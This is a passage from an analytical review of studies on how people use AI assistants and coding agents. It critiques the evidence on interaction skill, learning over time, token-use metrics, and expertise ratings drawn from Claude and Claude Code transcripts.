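If students rated themselves, the measure may reflect confidence more than skill. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI knowledge with their scores on objective tests. The average correlation was only 0.055, with an interval from −0.047 to 0.156. All three studies came from one research programme, so the correlation could differ elsewhere. The Texas students' ratings of their machine learning knowledge had a much higher correlation with their exam results (0.71), but knowledge of a subject may be easier to judge than skill in working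 with an assistant.

The finding about grades is also less certain than it sounds. A sample of 179 is small for comparing gains between types of student, and Anand and Idan report p-values for these comparisons but not effect sizes, so we can't tell whether the results rule out a useful advantage for students with high grades. They also don't test whether interaction skill mattered more than grades.

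Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with nine from the group with it, and the analysis covers only those who finished. The true benefit of ChatGPT could be larger than the estimate if the students who left were mostly struggling, or smaller if they were mostly strong students who resented the restriction.

#### The concept maps

The researchers split the beginners who had ChatGPT into four groups. One group got a concept map, an outline of the essential topics and the order in which to study them. These students averaged 0.45, against 0.38 for beginners with ChatGPT alone, and their marks were less spread out (a standard deviation of 0.14 against 0.22). Students with less interaction skill seemed to benefit most from the map. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

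Both results for the map have p-values between 0.05 and 0.10. If the random assignment was roughly even, none of the four groups had many more than 20 students, so a few very low marks could explain much of the difference in spread. The idea is still plausible, because a student who doesn't know the subject may not know what to ask, and the map supplies the questions. In that case, the map would be making up for missing domain knowledge as much as for missing interaction skill.

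### Six ways of using a coding assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) looked more closely at what people do with an assistant. They recruited 52 developers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as they could. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

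Developers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01), or about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as 17 per cent. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and sorted the developers who had used the assistant into six groups. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, lists their average results:

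| What the developers did | Number | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
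| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The developers in the last three rows did about as well as those without AI, or better. But the study randomly assigned only access to the assistant, and the developers chose how to use it, so the result doesn't establish that anyone can protect their learning by asking for explanations. Those who asked about concepts may have already understood similar libraries, or been more curious, and might have scored well anyway. Repeated debugging may also be a result of poor understanding rather than its cause, since a developer who doesn't understand the library will hit errors and keep asking the AI to fix them.

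The groups are also very small. The highest score in the table is the average of two people, so one different result could change it substantially. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish a causal link. To test for one, researchers would have to randomly assign developers to different ways of using the assistant.

### Whether this is one skill

Shen and Tamkin's results also show why skilled use is hard to define. Everyone with the assistant completed both tasks, and the developers who had the AI write everything finished fastest. An employer who needed the code that afternoon might call those developers the most skilled users, but one who needed developers to maintain it for the next year would probably prefer those who had asked about concepts.

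The three studies measured different things. Riedl and Weidmann measured correct answers with AI, Anand and Idan measured marks after studying with AI, and Shen and Tamkin measured what people knew when they could no longer use it. Shen and Tamkin did not measure prompting skill, which they list as a limitation. Nobody has shown that people who do well on one of these measures also do well on the others.

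A stable, general skill should appear in the same person on different days, with different models and in different kinds of work. Riedl and Weidmann's participants each worked with one model and answered questions in one subject, so the results cannot show that someone who is good at solving physics problems with GPT-4o would also be good at drafting a contract with Claude. The closest evidence in the study is a correlation of 0.80 between people's improvement on questions the AI could usually solve and their improvement on questions it usually could not. This suggests that, within one kind of task, the ability is not limited to easy questions.

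Some evidence suggests that people have lasting habits of checking AI output. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) describes a 13-item questionnaire about how critically people use AI, which its developers tested in six studies with 1,341 people. People gave similar answers when they took it again, and those with higher scores judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a chatbot. The questionnaire covers only one part of interaction skill, but unlike most self-ratings, it predicted actual behavior.

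Some people probably get more from an assistant than their solo ability would predict, but it is much less clear that they share one general skill. They could instead have several loosely related abilities, such as explaining a problem and spotting errors, each of which matters more in some tasks than in others. Employers should therefore be wary of using a single "AI skills" score to decide who gets a job or an AI subscription.

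### What a valid test would need

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, set out requirements for a test in which candidates can use AI. They are developing such a test themselves, so they have an interest in the idea, but their main point is sound. If the AI can complete a task alone, a candidate can paste in the instructions, submit the reply and pass. They call the success rate of the best such shortcut the task's "AI floor", and include it in the item response model:

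$$P(\theta) = c + (1-c)\,F(\theta)$$

Here $c$ is the AI floor, $\theta$ is the candidate's skill, and $F(\theta)$ is the probability that she can do the human part of the task. If she can't, she uses the shortcut, which works with probability $c$.

A high floor makes a task much less informative. A floor of $c$ multiplies the information the task gives about a candidate's skill by $1 - c/P(\theta)$, where $P(\theta)$ is her total chance of passing. Suppose the shortcut works 60 per cent of the time, and when it fails she has a 50 per cent chance of doing the human part. Her total chance of passing is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80 per cent, so the task gives 1 − 0.6/0.8, or a quarter, of the information it would give with no floor. The test would need four times as many of these tasks to measure her skill equally precisely.

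Peh and colleagues note that earlier research, including Riedl and Weidmann's, used tasks that nobody had screened this way. GPT-4o alone could answer 71 per cent of the ChatBench questions, and newer models could probably answer most of the rest. A test designer would have to measure how well the model does a task alone before using it, and again whenever the model changed.

A good test would mix tasks the AI gets right with tasks it gets wrong and score the two groups separately, to distinguish candidates who can judge an answer from those who are merely trusting or suspicious. Screening out easy tasks is not enough, because a test containing only tasks the AI gets wrong would reward people who never trust it.

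The test would also need many tasks because, as Peh and colleagues point out, performance on one task in practical tests generally predicts performance on another only weakly. Candidates should also do comparable tasks without AI, and more than the three that Riedl and Weidmann's participants had, so that interaction skill can be separated from domain expertise. Some should retake the test weeks later with a different model, to check whether their scores stay similar. The scores would also have to predict the quality or quantity of people's work with AI better than their unaided performance does.

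No existing test seems to meet all these requirements. Verí reviewed 24 publications on measuring AI skills and found none with a validated test of all the skills people need to supervise agents, such as limiting what an agent can access, recovering from its errors and checking its work independently. When Peh and colleagues tested their grading, only one of 155 simulated candidates who simply copied the AI's output passed. Peh and colleagues have not yet shown that people who pass do better work.

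## Claude chat logs: do people get better results with experience?

Most of the experiments above lasted a single session, so they could not show whether people improve over months of using an assistant. Companies that run assistants know when each user signed up, so they can compare newcomers with longer-standing users. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) made this comparison for Claude and found that the longer-standing users succeeded more often, though it is much less clear that experience was the reason.

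### Whom Anthropic compared

The comparison uses a sample of one million Claude.ai conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. Anthropic had Claude classify each one so that its researchers did not have to read people's chats. They counted users as experienced if they had signed up at least six months earlier, and as newer otherwise. This definition doesn't account for how often people used Claude, so someone who opened an account a year ago and used it twice a month counts as experienced. Anthropic says the results are similar with other definitions.

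The table gives some of the averages, which Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) reproduces in full.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that Claude judged successful | 66.7% | 73.1% |
| Conversations for work | 41.6% | 48.9% |
| Conversations for personal use | 44.3% | 40.3% |
| Conversations that hand over a whole task | 38.1% | 29.4% |
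| Conversations that work on a task over several rounds | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Years of schooling needed to understand the prompts | 11.5 | 12.3 |

Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements came out around the sample week and brought in many first-time users, so the newer group probably contained more casual users than usual.

### Success as judged by Claude

Nobody asked these users whether they got what they wanted. Claude assessed each transcript and decided whether it had completed the task.

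Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues introduced this measure in January 2026 in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They checked it by comparing Claude's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, which they had permission to read because the users had sent feedback. A simple version of the question matched the human ratings better than a more elaborate one. They claim only "directional accuracy", meaning that higher scores should go with more real success, and warn against treating the figures as exact. In their sample from November 2025, Claude judged 67 per cent of chats successful. The rate was 78 per cent for chats about managing everyday life and 61 per cent for those about software.

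If Claude's error rates as a judge are the same for both groups, its errors make the gap between them look smaller than it is and don't create a false one. Suppose Claude correctly identifies 85 per cent of successes and 85 per cent of failures in each group. The measured gap is then the true gap multiplied by 0.7 (0.85 + 0.85 − 1), so a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 7.

Errors that affect one group more than the other are a bigger concern. If a user copies a draft and finds a serious mistake in it the next day, the transcript still looks like a success, while a user who keeps working on the draft in the chat leaves a record of the problem and perhaps of the repair. Experienced users more often keep working in the chat, so Claude may judge their conversations differently even when the final result is equally good. They may also state their goals more clearly, which could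 make Claude more likely to conclude that it had met them. It is hard to say whether such errors make the gap look larger or smaller.

### Ten per cent, or three to five points

Anthropic's headline finding is that experienced users have a 10 per cent higher success rate. This is a relative difference between success rates of 73.1 and 66.7 per cent. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that the gap is 6.4 percentage points. It also means that experienced users failed about a fifth less often (26.9 per cent against 33.3).

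Anthropic then used three regressions to find out how much of the gap remains when the two groups' conversations are more alike.

| Conversations compared | Experienced users' lead |
|---|---|
| All conversations | About 5 points |
| Conversations about the same task | About 3 points |
| The same, also adjusting for model, type of use and country | About 4 points |

The simplest regression just subtracts one group's success rate from the other's. Its result is a little below 6.4, perhaps because the regressions use a different extract of the data.

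The within-task regression compares users only with others doing the same narrowly defined task, such as financial analysis and valuation of specific companies. An invented example shows why this reduces the gap. Suppose people use Claude for only two tasks, proofreading and finding bugs. Newer users succeed 90 per cent of the time at proofreading and 50 per cent at finding bugs, while experienced users succeed 93 and 53 per cent of the time. Newer users split their conversations evenly between the two tasks, so their average is 70 per cent. Experienced users spend 55 per cent of theirs on proofreading, so their average is 75 per cent. Experienced users lead by 3 points on each task but by 5 overall, and the other 2 points come from doing more proofreading, where Claude succeeds more often.

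This is slightly surprising, because experienced users brought tasks that seem harder. In the November data, Anthropic had found that Claude succeeded at 66 per cent of tasks that require a college degree and 70 per cent of those that require less than a high school education. Experienced users' tasks must have suited Claude better in some other way. They may have stopped asking for things it does badly.

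If so, the within-task comparison removes part of what we want to measure, because choosing suitable tasks is an interaction skill. The 3-point estimate is closer to the effect of how people handle a task they have already chosen. The 5-point estimate includes the effect of that choice, but also differences in what people's jobs require.

Adjusting for the model, the type of use and the country raises the estimate again. Such adjustments raise an estimate when the group that does better also spends more time where success is rarer. Experienced users use Claude for work more often, for example, and a budget for a client may have to meet stricter requirements than a budget for a holiday. The change is small, and Anthropic added these controls together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

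With full controls, the lead is about 4 points, or about 6 per cent in relative terms. In its summary, Anthropic gives the 10 per cent figure, which is the gap before any adjustment, and says that task selection, country and other factors do not explain the association. These factors explain part of it, but not all.

### What experienced users did differently

Experienced users were less likely to hand Claude a whole task and accept the result with little discussion. They more often revised work with it over several rounds, asked it to explain things or had it check something they had written. Their uses were also more varied. The types of request whose users had been on Claude the longest included AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for startups, while those with the newest users included haikus, sports scores and party food.

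Users' prompts required almost one more year of schooling to understand for each additional year since the users signed up. Claude also estimated these years of schooling. An expert's prompt can require more education to understand even if the task is no harder for Claude.

Anthropic had suspected that experienced users would delegate more to Claude, and takes these results as evidence against that. One reason for caution is that Claude's freedom to make its own decisions, which Anthropic rates from 1 to 5, was almost the same for both groups (3.42 for newer users and 3.40 for experienced ones). Experienced users seem to have stayed more involved without giving Claude noticeably less discretion.

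Some of the delegation may also have moved out of the chat sample. Coding work has been shifting from the chat service to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which the sample doesn't include. If experienced users switched to Claude Code for the jobs they hand over completely, their remaining chats would involve more back-and-forth even if they were delegating as much as before.

In a later report in the same series, Anthropic found that people who produced a blog post or article in the chat service or in Cowork, its agent for office work, typically went through 13 rounds of messages, while those who used Claude Code typically wrote one prompt. The habits of experienced chat users may therefore be a poor guide for someone who works mainly with agents.

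It is also unclear whether experienced users succeed more often because they revise over several rounds. In the November data, Claude judged 67 per cent of chats successful, but only 49 per cent of requests sent through Anthropic's interface for developers, where each record contains a single exchange. Appel and colleagues suggest that the chance to clarify and correct may partly explain the gap. But the two services also handle different tasks, and businesses use the developer interface heavily for automated work. None of the three regressions tests whether experienced users still do better than less experienced users who revise equally often.

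### Practice, early adopters and people who left

The most obvious explanation is learning by doing. Over six months, people may discover which tasks suit Claude, what background it needs and how to recover from a bad answer. They get frequent feedback because they can often tell whether a reply is useful.

But early adopters may have been different from the start. Someone who signed up for Claude in 2024 is more likely to be a programmer, or to enjoy experimenting with software, than someone who signed up after seeing a Super Bowl advertisement. Anthropic controls for the simplest differences that could explain early adopters' success, which are their tasks, choice of model and country.

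The controls can't account for differences between people doing the same task. Two users may both ask for a company valuation, but one has valued companies for twenty years and the other has never done it before. In the regressions, they differ only in their sign-up dates. Subject knowledge could matter a good deal, since Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) associates it with Claude doing more work per instruction in coding sessions. Patience, writing ability and enthusiasm could matter too.

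The gap could also arise because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 100 people sign up, half of whom succeed 80 per cent of the time and half 60 per cent, and nobody ever improves. Their average success rate is 70 per cent. Within six months, 30 of the less successful users give up. If the remaining 70 people use Claude equally often, they succeed 74.3 per cent of the time, 4.3 points more than a new group like the original 100. That difference is about the size of the lead with full controls.

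Adjusting for the task doesn't solve this, because less successful users may stop using Claude whatever their tasks are. The sample contains no conversations from people who signed up a year ago and no longer use Claude. It also gives more weight to frequent users, so even people who cut back after poor results would affect the average in the same way.

Anthropic acknowledges both problems and calls its results "consistent with learning-by-doing", but elsewhere in the report it presents them as evidence that experienced users "have developed habits and strategies". Press coverage has tended to make this stronger claim. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* treats learning as an established result. PPC Land quotes Peter McCrory, one of the lead authors, describing a person who at first uses Claude like a search bar and six months later gets very different results.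 That may well happen, but the study compared different people in the same week and did not follow anyone for six months.

One advantage of comparing everyone in the same week is that both groups had access to the same generation of models, so general improvements in Claude can't explain why one did better.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Following the same people from the day they sign up would be more informative. Researchers call such records panel data, and could analyse them with an equation much like the one for the support agents:

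$$S_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + f(m_{it}) + \epsilon_{it}$$

Here $S_{it}$ is person $i$'s success rate in month $t$, and $f(m_{it})$ is the effect of having used Claude for $m_{it}$ months. As before, $\alpha_i$ is her usual level and $\delta_t$ is the effect of the month, which now covers events such as the release of a new model. A user who was good from the start has a high $\alpha_i$, so the method would not count her talent as learning. People who leave would also distort the estimate less, because the method compares each person with herself, but the results would still mostly describe those who stayed.

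If success rises steadily, researchers can't tell how much of the rise comes from learning and how much from better models, because everyone gains a month of experience each calendar month. They could partly separate the two by rerunning people's early and late prompts on one fixed model, much as Jahani and colleagues did with image prompts. This works best for opening messages, since later ones respond to the model's replies.

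Changing tools also complicate the existing panel evidence. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed individual Anthropic employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Differences in talent between employees cannot explain this result. But the finding is about adopting new tools rather than practicing with the same one, and Anthropic's staff are far from typical users.

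Randomising when people start would be better still. An employer with 2,000 staff could give a randomly chosen half an assistant in January and the other half in July, then set everyone the same tasks in August with the same model. Any difference beyond chance would come from the extra six months. The employer would also have to test people who had stopped using the assistant, to avoid the problem of departures. Graders who did not know anyone's start date could mark the work, so the study would not have to rely on Claude's ratings of its own performance.

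Anthropic expects that more data will help it separate learning from the other explanations. Its later report links survey answers from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude, but does not repeat the comparison of success rates. It uses the time since a person signed up as a proxy for enthusiasm, because this distinguishes early adopters from later ones. That is reasonable, but it also makes a gap between old and new users weak evidence of learning, since the gap could reflect enthusiasm instead.

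### OpenAI's sevenfold difference

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that the "typical power user" of ChatGPT uses seven times as much of its "thinking capabilities" as the typical user. People often cite this much larger figure as evidence of how unevenly AI benefits its users. A "capability overhang" is the gap between what AI tools can do and how people typically use them.

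OpenAI's comparison of power users and typical users covers only subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs 20 US dollars a month. OpenAI ranked these subscribers by how many reasoning tokens they used in a month. Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. The power user is at the 95th percentile, so 95 per cent of subscribers use fewer, and the typical user is at the median.

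Power users also used almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message. If these are roughly the same people, they must send two to three times as many messages as the typical user, and the sevenfold difference reflects both more messages and more reasoning per message.

Anthropic grouped people by when they signed up and then compared their success, so it could have found no difference between the groups. OpenAI grouped people by how much reasoning they used and then reported that same quantity. The 95th percentile is always at least as high as the median, so OpenAI's comparison shows only the size of the gap, not whether heavy users had more experience or got better results.

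OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later described the result differently, saying that "frontier users" use seven times as much "intelligence" as the "average user" (Fortune, 2026). The average can be much higher than the median when a few people use far more than everyone else. If the logarithm of use follows a bell curve, for example, seven times the median is only about 3.5 times the average.

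#### Why heavier use is not greater value

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) says that power users apply advanced capabilities to more tasks and "as a result they can produce more economically valuable work". Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) says that differences in use between countries "already translate into real productivity gains", but counting tokens can't establish either claim.

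Reasoning tokens measure an input to work, like hours or electricity. A user who explains a problem badly and needs five attempts may use more tokens than one who gets the same answer on the first. A skilled user may also use fewer by choosing a faster model for a simple job. Someone who spends the evening on difficult logic puzzles will use many reasoning tokens without producing anything of economic value.

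OpenAI's main evidence for a link with productivity is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 businesses, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. Workers estimated these savings themselves, and people whose jobs suit AI may both use more features and save more time. In *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, the German technology site heise online criticises the company for equating reasoning with productivity and notes that OpenAI would benefit from heavier use. In its method note, OpenAI calls the measure only one proxy for how deeply people use AI and says that limiting the comparison to Plus subscribers probably introduces some selection bias.

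Conversations about better-paid work tend to use more computing. In Anthropic's later report, work conversations on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. But there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. A short answer about a dangerous combination of drugs may be worth far more than a long statistical analysis.

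A success rate counts a good haiku and a good company valuation equally, so it doesn't measure value. It also leaves out how many tasks a person completes. An experienced user who brings more valuable work to Claude, or much more of it, could benefit far more than a 4-point lead suggests. Measuring that benefit would require logs that show what people did with Claude's answers after they closed the chat.

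## Claude Code sessions: coding background against knowledge of the problem

Sessions with coding agents provide better evidence of success than chats do, because they can end with a program that passes its tests. Anthropic used this evidence in a June 2026 report on Claude Code, which covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People succeeded more often when they seemed to understand their problem, while software workers did only slightly better than everyone else. The main weakness is that Claude judged both people's understanding and their success from the same transcripts.

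The sample includes only sessions in which a person exchanged messages with Claude, so it leaves out automated use. People wrote, fixed or tested code in 56 per cent of the sessions, ran software in 17 per cent, planned changes or explored existing systems in 14 per cent, and analysed data or produced documents in 13 per cent.

### Who decides what

Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as finished) but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions (how to do it, such as which files to change). A shop owner who wants a program to warn her about low stock might decide what counts as low and who gets the warning, and leave the programming language and the code to Claude.

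A typical session has about four prompts, each leading to an average of ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions. These percentages give every decision equal weight, although a bad choice of goal can matter more than many good choices about which files to use.

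### Expertise at a task

Claude also rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely she framed her instructions, what she asked Claude to verify, and whether she tended to correct Claude or the reverse.

The expertise rating applies to the task, not to the person's job. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python. She tells Claude exactly which rules a Python script must follow to reconcile the accounts, and notices that the script mishandles an unusual case at the end of the month. She counts as an expert at that task. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust, another programming language, counts as a beginner at Rust. By the same logic, the accountant would probably get a low rating if she asked for a video game.

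### What counts as success

A model first classified each user as having succeeded, partly succeeded or failed at their goal. It then looked for evidence, such as passing tests, the user's explicit confirmation, or a commit, which saves a change to the project's permanent record. A session counted as a "verified success" if the model classified it as a success and found at least one piece of hard evidence. Anthropic left out the 7.7 per cent of sessions with no clear goal.

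A session "hit trouble" if it contained clear evidence of failure, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. It was "abandoned" if it hit trouble, failed and produced no code.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions: verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| All sessions: at least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Sessions that hit trouble: verified success | 4% | 15% (experts) |
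| Sessions that hit trouble: at least partial success | 60% | 80–81% |
| Sessions that hit trouble: abandoned | 19% | 5–7% |

Claude also did more for each prompt from an expert, taking 12 actions and writing 3,200 words, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Much of this difference seems to come from the work being done. When Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the family of Claude models, each step up the scale went with 9 per cent more actions and 13 per cent more output. Over four steps, that compounds to about 41 per cent more actions and 63 per cent more output, far less than the unadjusted differences. As with OpenAI's reasoning tokens, more output also doesn't necessarily mean more value.

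The results for sessions that hit trouble are harder to interpret. Experts hit trouble less often, and their troubled sessions had about twice the estimated value of novices', so they were probably stuck on harder problems. Anthropic warns that this may account for part of the gap in recovery rates. But harder problems should make recovery less likely, so the comparison could just as well understate the experts' advantage. It could also overstate it, because a user's objection to Claude's output can count as a sign of both expertise and trouble. Some of the experts' "troubled" sessions may therefore be ones in which they caught a small mistake and Claude fixed it.

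### Why a working knowledge might be enough

Verified success rises by at least 13 percentage points from novice to intermediate, but only about five from intermediate to expert. This may be because Claude handles most of the execution, so the user mainly has to know what she wants and recognise when she hasn't got it. An accountant with a few years' experience can do that for most month-end scripts. Thirty years' experience would help with rare cases, but these may not come up in most sessions.

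If this is right, a large share of people who are reasonably competent at their jobs can direct a coding agent well, not only the leading specialists. People who don't yet understand the problem would have more difficulty. Handing over the work may also make it harder for them to learn, since the developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial learned less about a new library when they had an assistant.

The same pattern has less interesting possible explanations. Some "novice" sessions may come from people who were just trying out the tool, typed one vague request and left. A model may also distinguish novices from intermediate users but confuse intermediate users with experts, which would make the success rates of those two groups look more alike. Or experts may attempt harder problems than the controls account for.

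Experts could also succeed more often with Claude than novices do and still gain less from it. Suppose novices would never have succeeded without Claude and experts would have succeeded 25 per cent of the time. Success rates of 15 and 33 per cent with Claude would mean that novices gained 15 percentage points and experts eight. The report didn't measure success rates without AI, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the least experienced support agents gained most from their assistant.

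### Software workers and everyone else

Anthropic also had a model infer each user's occupation from clues such as file names, vocabulary and documents. It could do this in about 70 per cent of sessions. Anthropic told the model not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who writes a script to find missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer.

People in software-related occupations reached verified success in about 30 per cent of their sessions, and people in other occupations in about 26 per cent. In sessions that added or changed code, the rates were 34 and 29 per cent. When partial success is included, the rates are nearly equal, at 89 and 88 per cent. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than that group. Managers may be good at directing an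 agent, but they may also be more likely to tell Claude that they got what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

These figures are encouraging for people who can't program, but they have three limitations. The success rates aren't adjusted for the difficulty of the task, so they don't show that a lawyer could do a software engineer's work. The lawyer may be asking for a simple script while the engineer is changing a payment system. Occupation is a poor guide to whether someone can code, since many scientists and financial analysts program regularly. And the lawyers who use Claude Code are probably more comfortable with software than most lawyers.

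Success rates rose for both software workers and people in other occupations over the seven months, and the gap between them stayed about the same. Better models therefore seem to have helped both groups about equally.

### Two ratings from one transcript

Anthropic concludes that knowledge of the problem matters more than a background in coding, but how well a session goes can affect how expert its user looks. When Claude understands a request and the code works, the user's instructions seem clear in hindsight. A user whose session goes badly may repeat herself, get confused and need Claude to correct her. An abandoned session may also be too short for her to show what she knows.

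Even a modest bias of this kind could have a large effect. Suppose that expertise makes no difference and that 250 of 1,000 sessions succeed. A model that reads the whole transcript labels the user skilled in 60 per cent of the successes (150 sessions) but only 40 per cent of the other sessions (300). The "skilled" users then succeed 33 per cent of the time (150 out of 450) and the rest 18 per cent (100 out of 550). That difference is nearly as large as the gap between experts and novices in the report. The reported gap is probably not entirely due to this bias, but we can't tell from the transcripts how much of it is.

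The definitions of expertise and verified success also overlap. What a user asks Claude to verify affects her expertise rating, and a passing test is evidence of verified success, so asking Claude to run the tests can raise both. A user whose program works equally well but who closes the window without testing it or thanking Claude may leave no hard evidence of success. This overlap can't explain the whole gap, because novices also do worse on partial success, which requires no such evidence, although that measure depends entirely on the model's judgment.

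It is also unclear whether the rating measures domain expertise. Most accounts of interaction skill also describe precise instructions, useful checks and timely corrections. A tax specialist who types "fix this" would look like a novice, and someone with average knowledge who writes excellent prompts could look like an expert. Knowledge of software can count too, since the user in the report's example of an expert session shows deep knowledge of the code and the technical environment. The rating therefore mixes subject knowledge, coding knowledge and skill in using the agent.

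The comparison between expertise and occupation is somewhat biased towards Anthropic's conclusion. Job title is a rough proxy for coding ability, so the gap between occupations probably understates how much coding ability matters. The gap between novices and experts may overstate how much subject knowledge matters, because the expertise rating comes from the session itself.

### What the controls and telemetry can fix

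For the success rates in the table, Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separated software workers from others. This accounts for some simple alternative explanations, such as experts succeeding more often because they mostly ask for analysis while novices mostly ask for repairs. Comparing sessions from the same month also accounts for general improvements in Claude.

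But the model also estimated the type, value and subject of the work from the transcripts, and two tasks worth the same on a freelance marketplace can differ in difficulty. The controls don't cover patience, general ability or how long someone has used Claude Code. Most importantly, they can't remove the circularity, because even among sessions on exactly the same task, the successful ones would still tend to make their users look better.

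Telemetry, the automatic record of what the software did, provides a more independent check. More than 90 per cent of the sessions that the model classified as creating or changing code had code changes in the telemetry. This is good evidence that the model can identify the type of work, but not that the code was correct or that the model can identify an expert. The figures for abandoned sessions rest partly on telemetry, which can confirm that a session produced no code, but the model still judges the user's expertise from the transcript.

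The ratings also agreed with those of a stronger model in most sessions. But two models could easily share the same bias, and Anthropic thinks the sessions may be too long and complex for human ratings to be a reliable standard.

OpenAI checked a simpler label against personnel records. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) had a model sort users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, into developers, other knowledge workers and personal users based on their requests. They then compared the results with job titles for a small sample of employees. The model labelled over 90 per cent of engineers as developers and over 90 per cent of sales staff as other knowledge workers. Expertise is harder to check because it isn't in personnel files, but researchers could give volunteers a short test of the subject before they start.

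They could also show the model that rates expertise only the user's first message, so that it can't see the outcome. If the rating still predicted success, the reason couldn't be that the model rates users as more expert when their sessions go smoothly. Outsiders can't easily run this test. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold the data on real use, and that their published analyses often answer the companies' own questions. It describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude usage and Anthropic collected the data for them. A similar arrangement would be one way for outsiders to run the test.

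### Evidence from outside the transcript

One laboratory study avoids the circularity by measuring people's skills separately. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, tested 100 students in Zurich on computer science, writing and general reasoning. Either before or after the tests, each student used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to copy or extend small applications, such as a meal planner. They could see the application but never its code. One of the researchers graded the results without knowing who had made them.

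Scores on the computer science test correlated at 0.39 with the quality of the applications, and scores for writing at 0.29. After adjustment for general reasoning, the correlation for computer science was still 0.28, but the one for writing fell to 0.19, which could be due to chance. Students did slightly worse if they used language models more often, so familiarity with AI doesn't explain the advantage of those who knew more computer science.

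The study suggests that a coding background can help even people who never look at the code, perhaps because it teaches them to break a problem into parts and describe exactly what a program should do. But all the students had taken an introductory computer science course, and none of the tasks required knowledge of another profession, so Thorgeirsson and colleagues could not test whether, for example, an accountant's knowledge of accounting matters more than a coding background.

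Anthropic acknowledges that its data also don't show what people do with the code afterwards. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of coding sessions that supplied many of Anthropic's examples, a model gave 87.5 per cent of the sessions a success rating of 50 or higher. Yet *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports that only 44 per cent of the code that agents wrote in the collection survived into final commits. These figures suggest that a session can look successful even if much of its output goes unused. The other 56 per cent was not all wasted, however, because developers often throw away drafts on the way to a good result.

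Code that people keep may not lead to a finished product either. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to study how much gains on single tasks increase final output. According to Johnston and colleagues' summary, the gains may not fully carry over, because people still have to do the later steps.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a similar result from a randomised trial with social scientists, who know their subject but are mostly not software engineers. Researchers recruited people who did not yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. After six months, this group had started 14 per cent more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

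Six months is a short time to finish a paper, and access changed people's habits only moderately. In the group given access, 42 per cent used AI for analysis, against 35 per cent of the control group. The trial also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own. They had produced more research than researchers who had not adopted them, but they may have been more productive before they used an agent. The same could be true of the people in the 400,000 Claude Code sessions, who also chose to use the tool.

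## METR's trials with software developers: misjudged gains and missing participants

In its two trials, METR randomly decided for each task whether experienced software developers could use AI, whereas the people in the Claude Code sessions chose for themselves. In early 2025 the developers were slower with AI but believed it had made them faster. Later that year they seem to have been faster with it, but many of those who expected the largest gains declined to take part or kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial.

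### Sixteen developers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported the first trial. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects, whose code is public. The projects were large and mature, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

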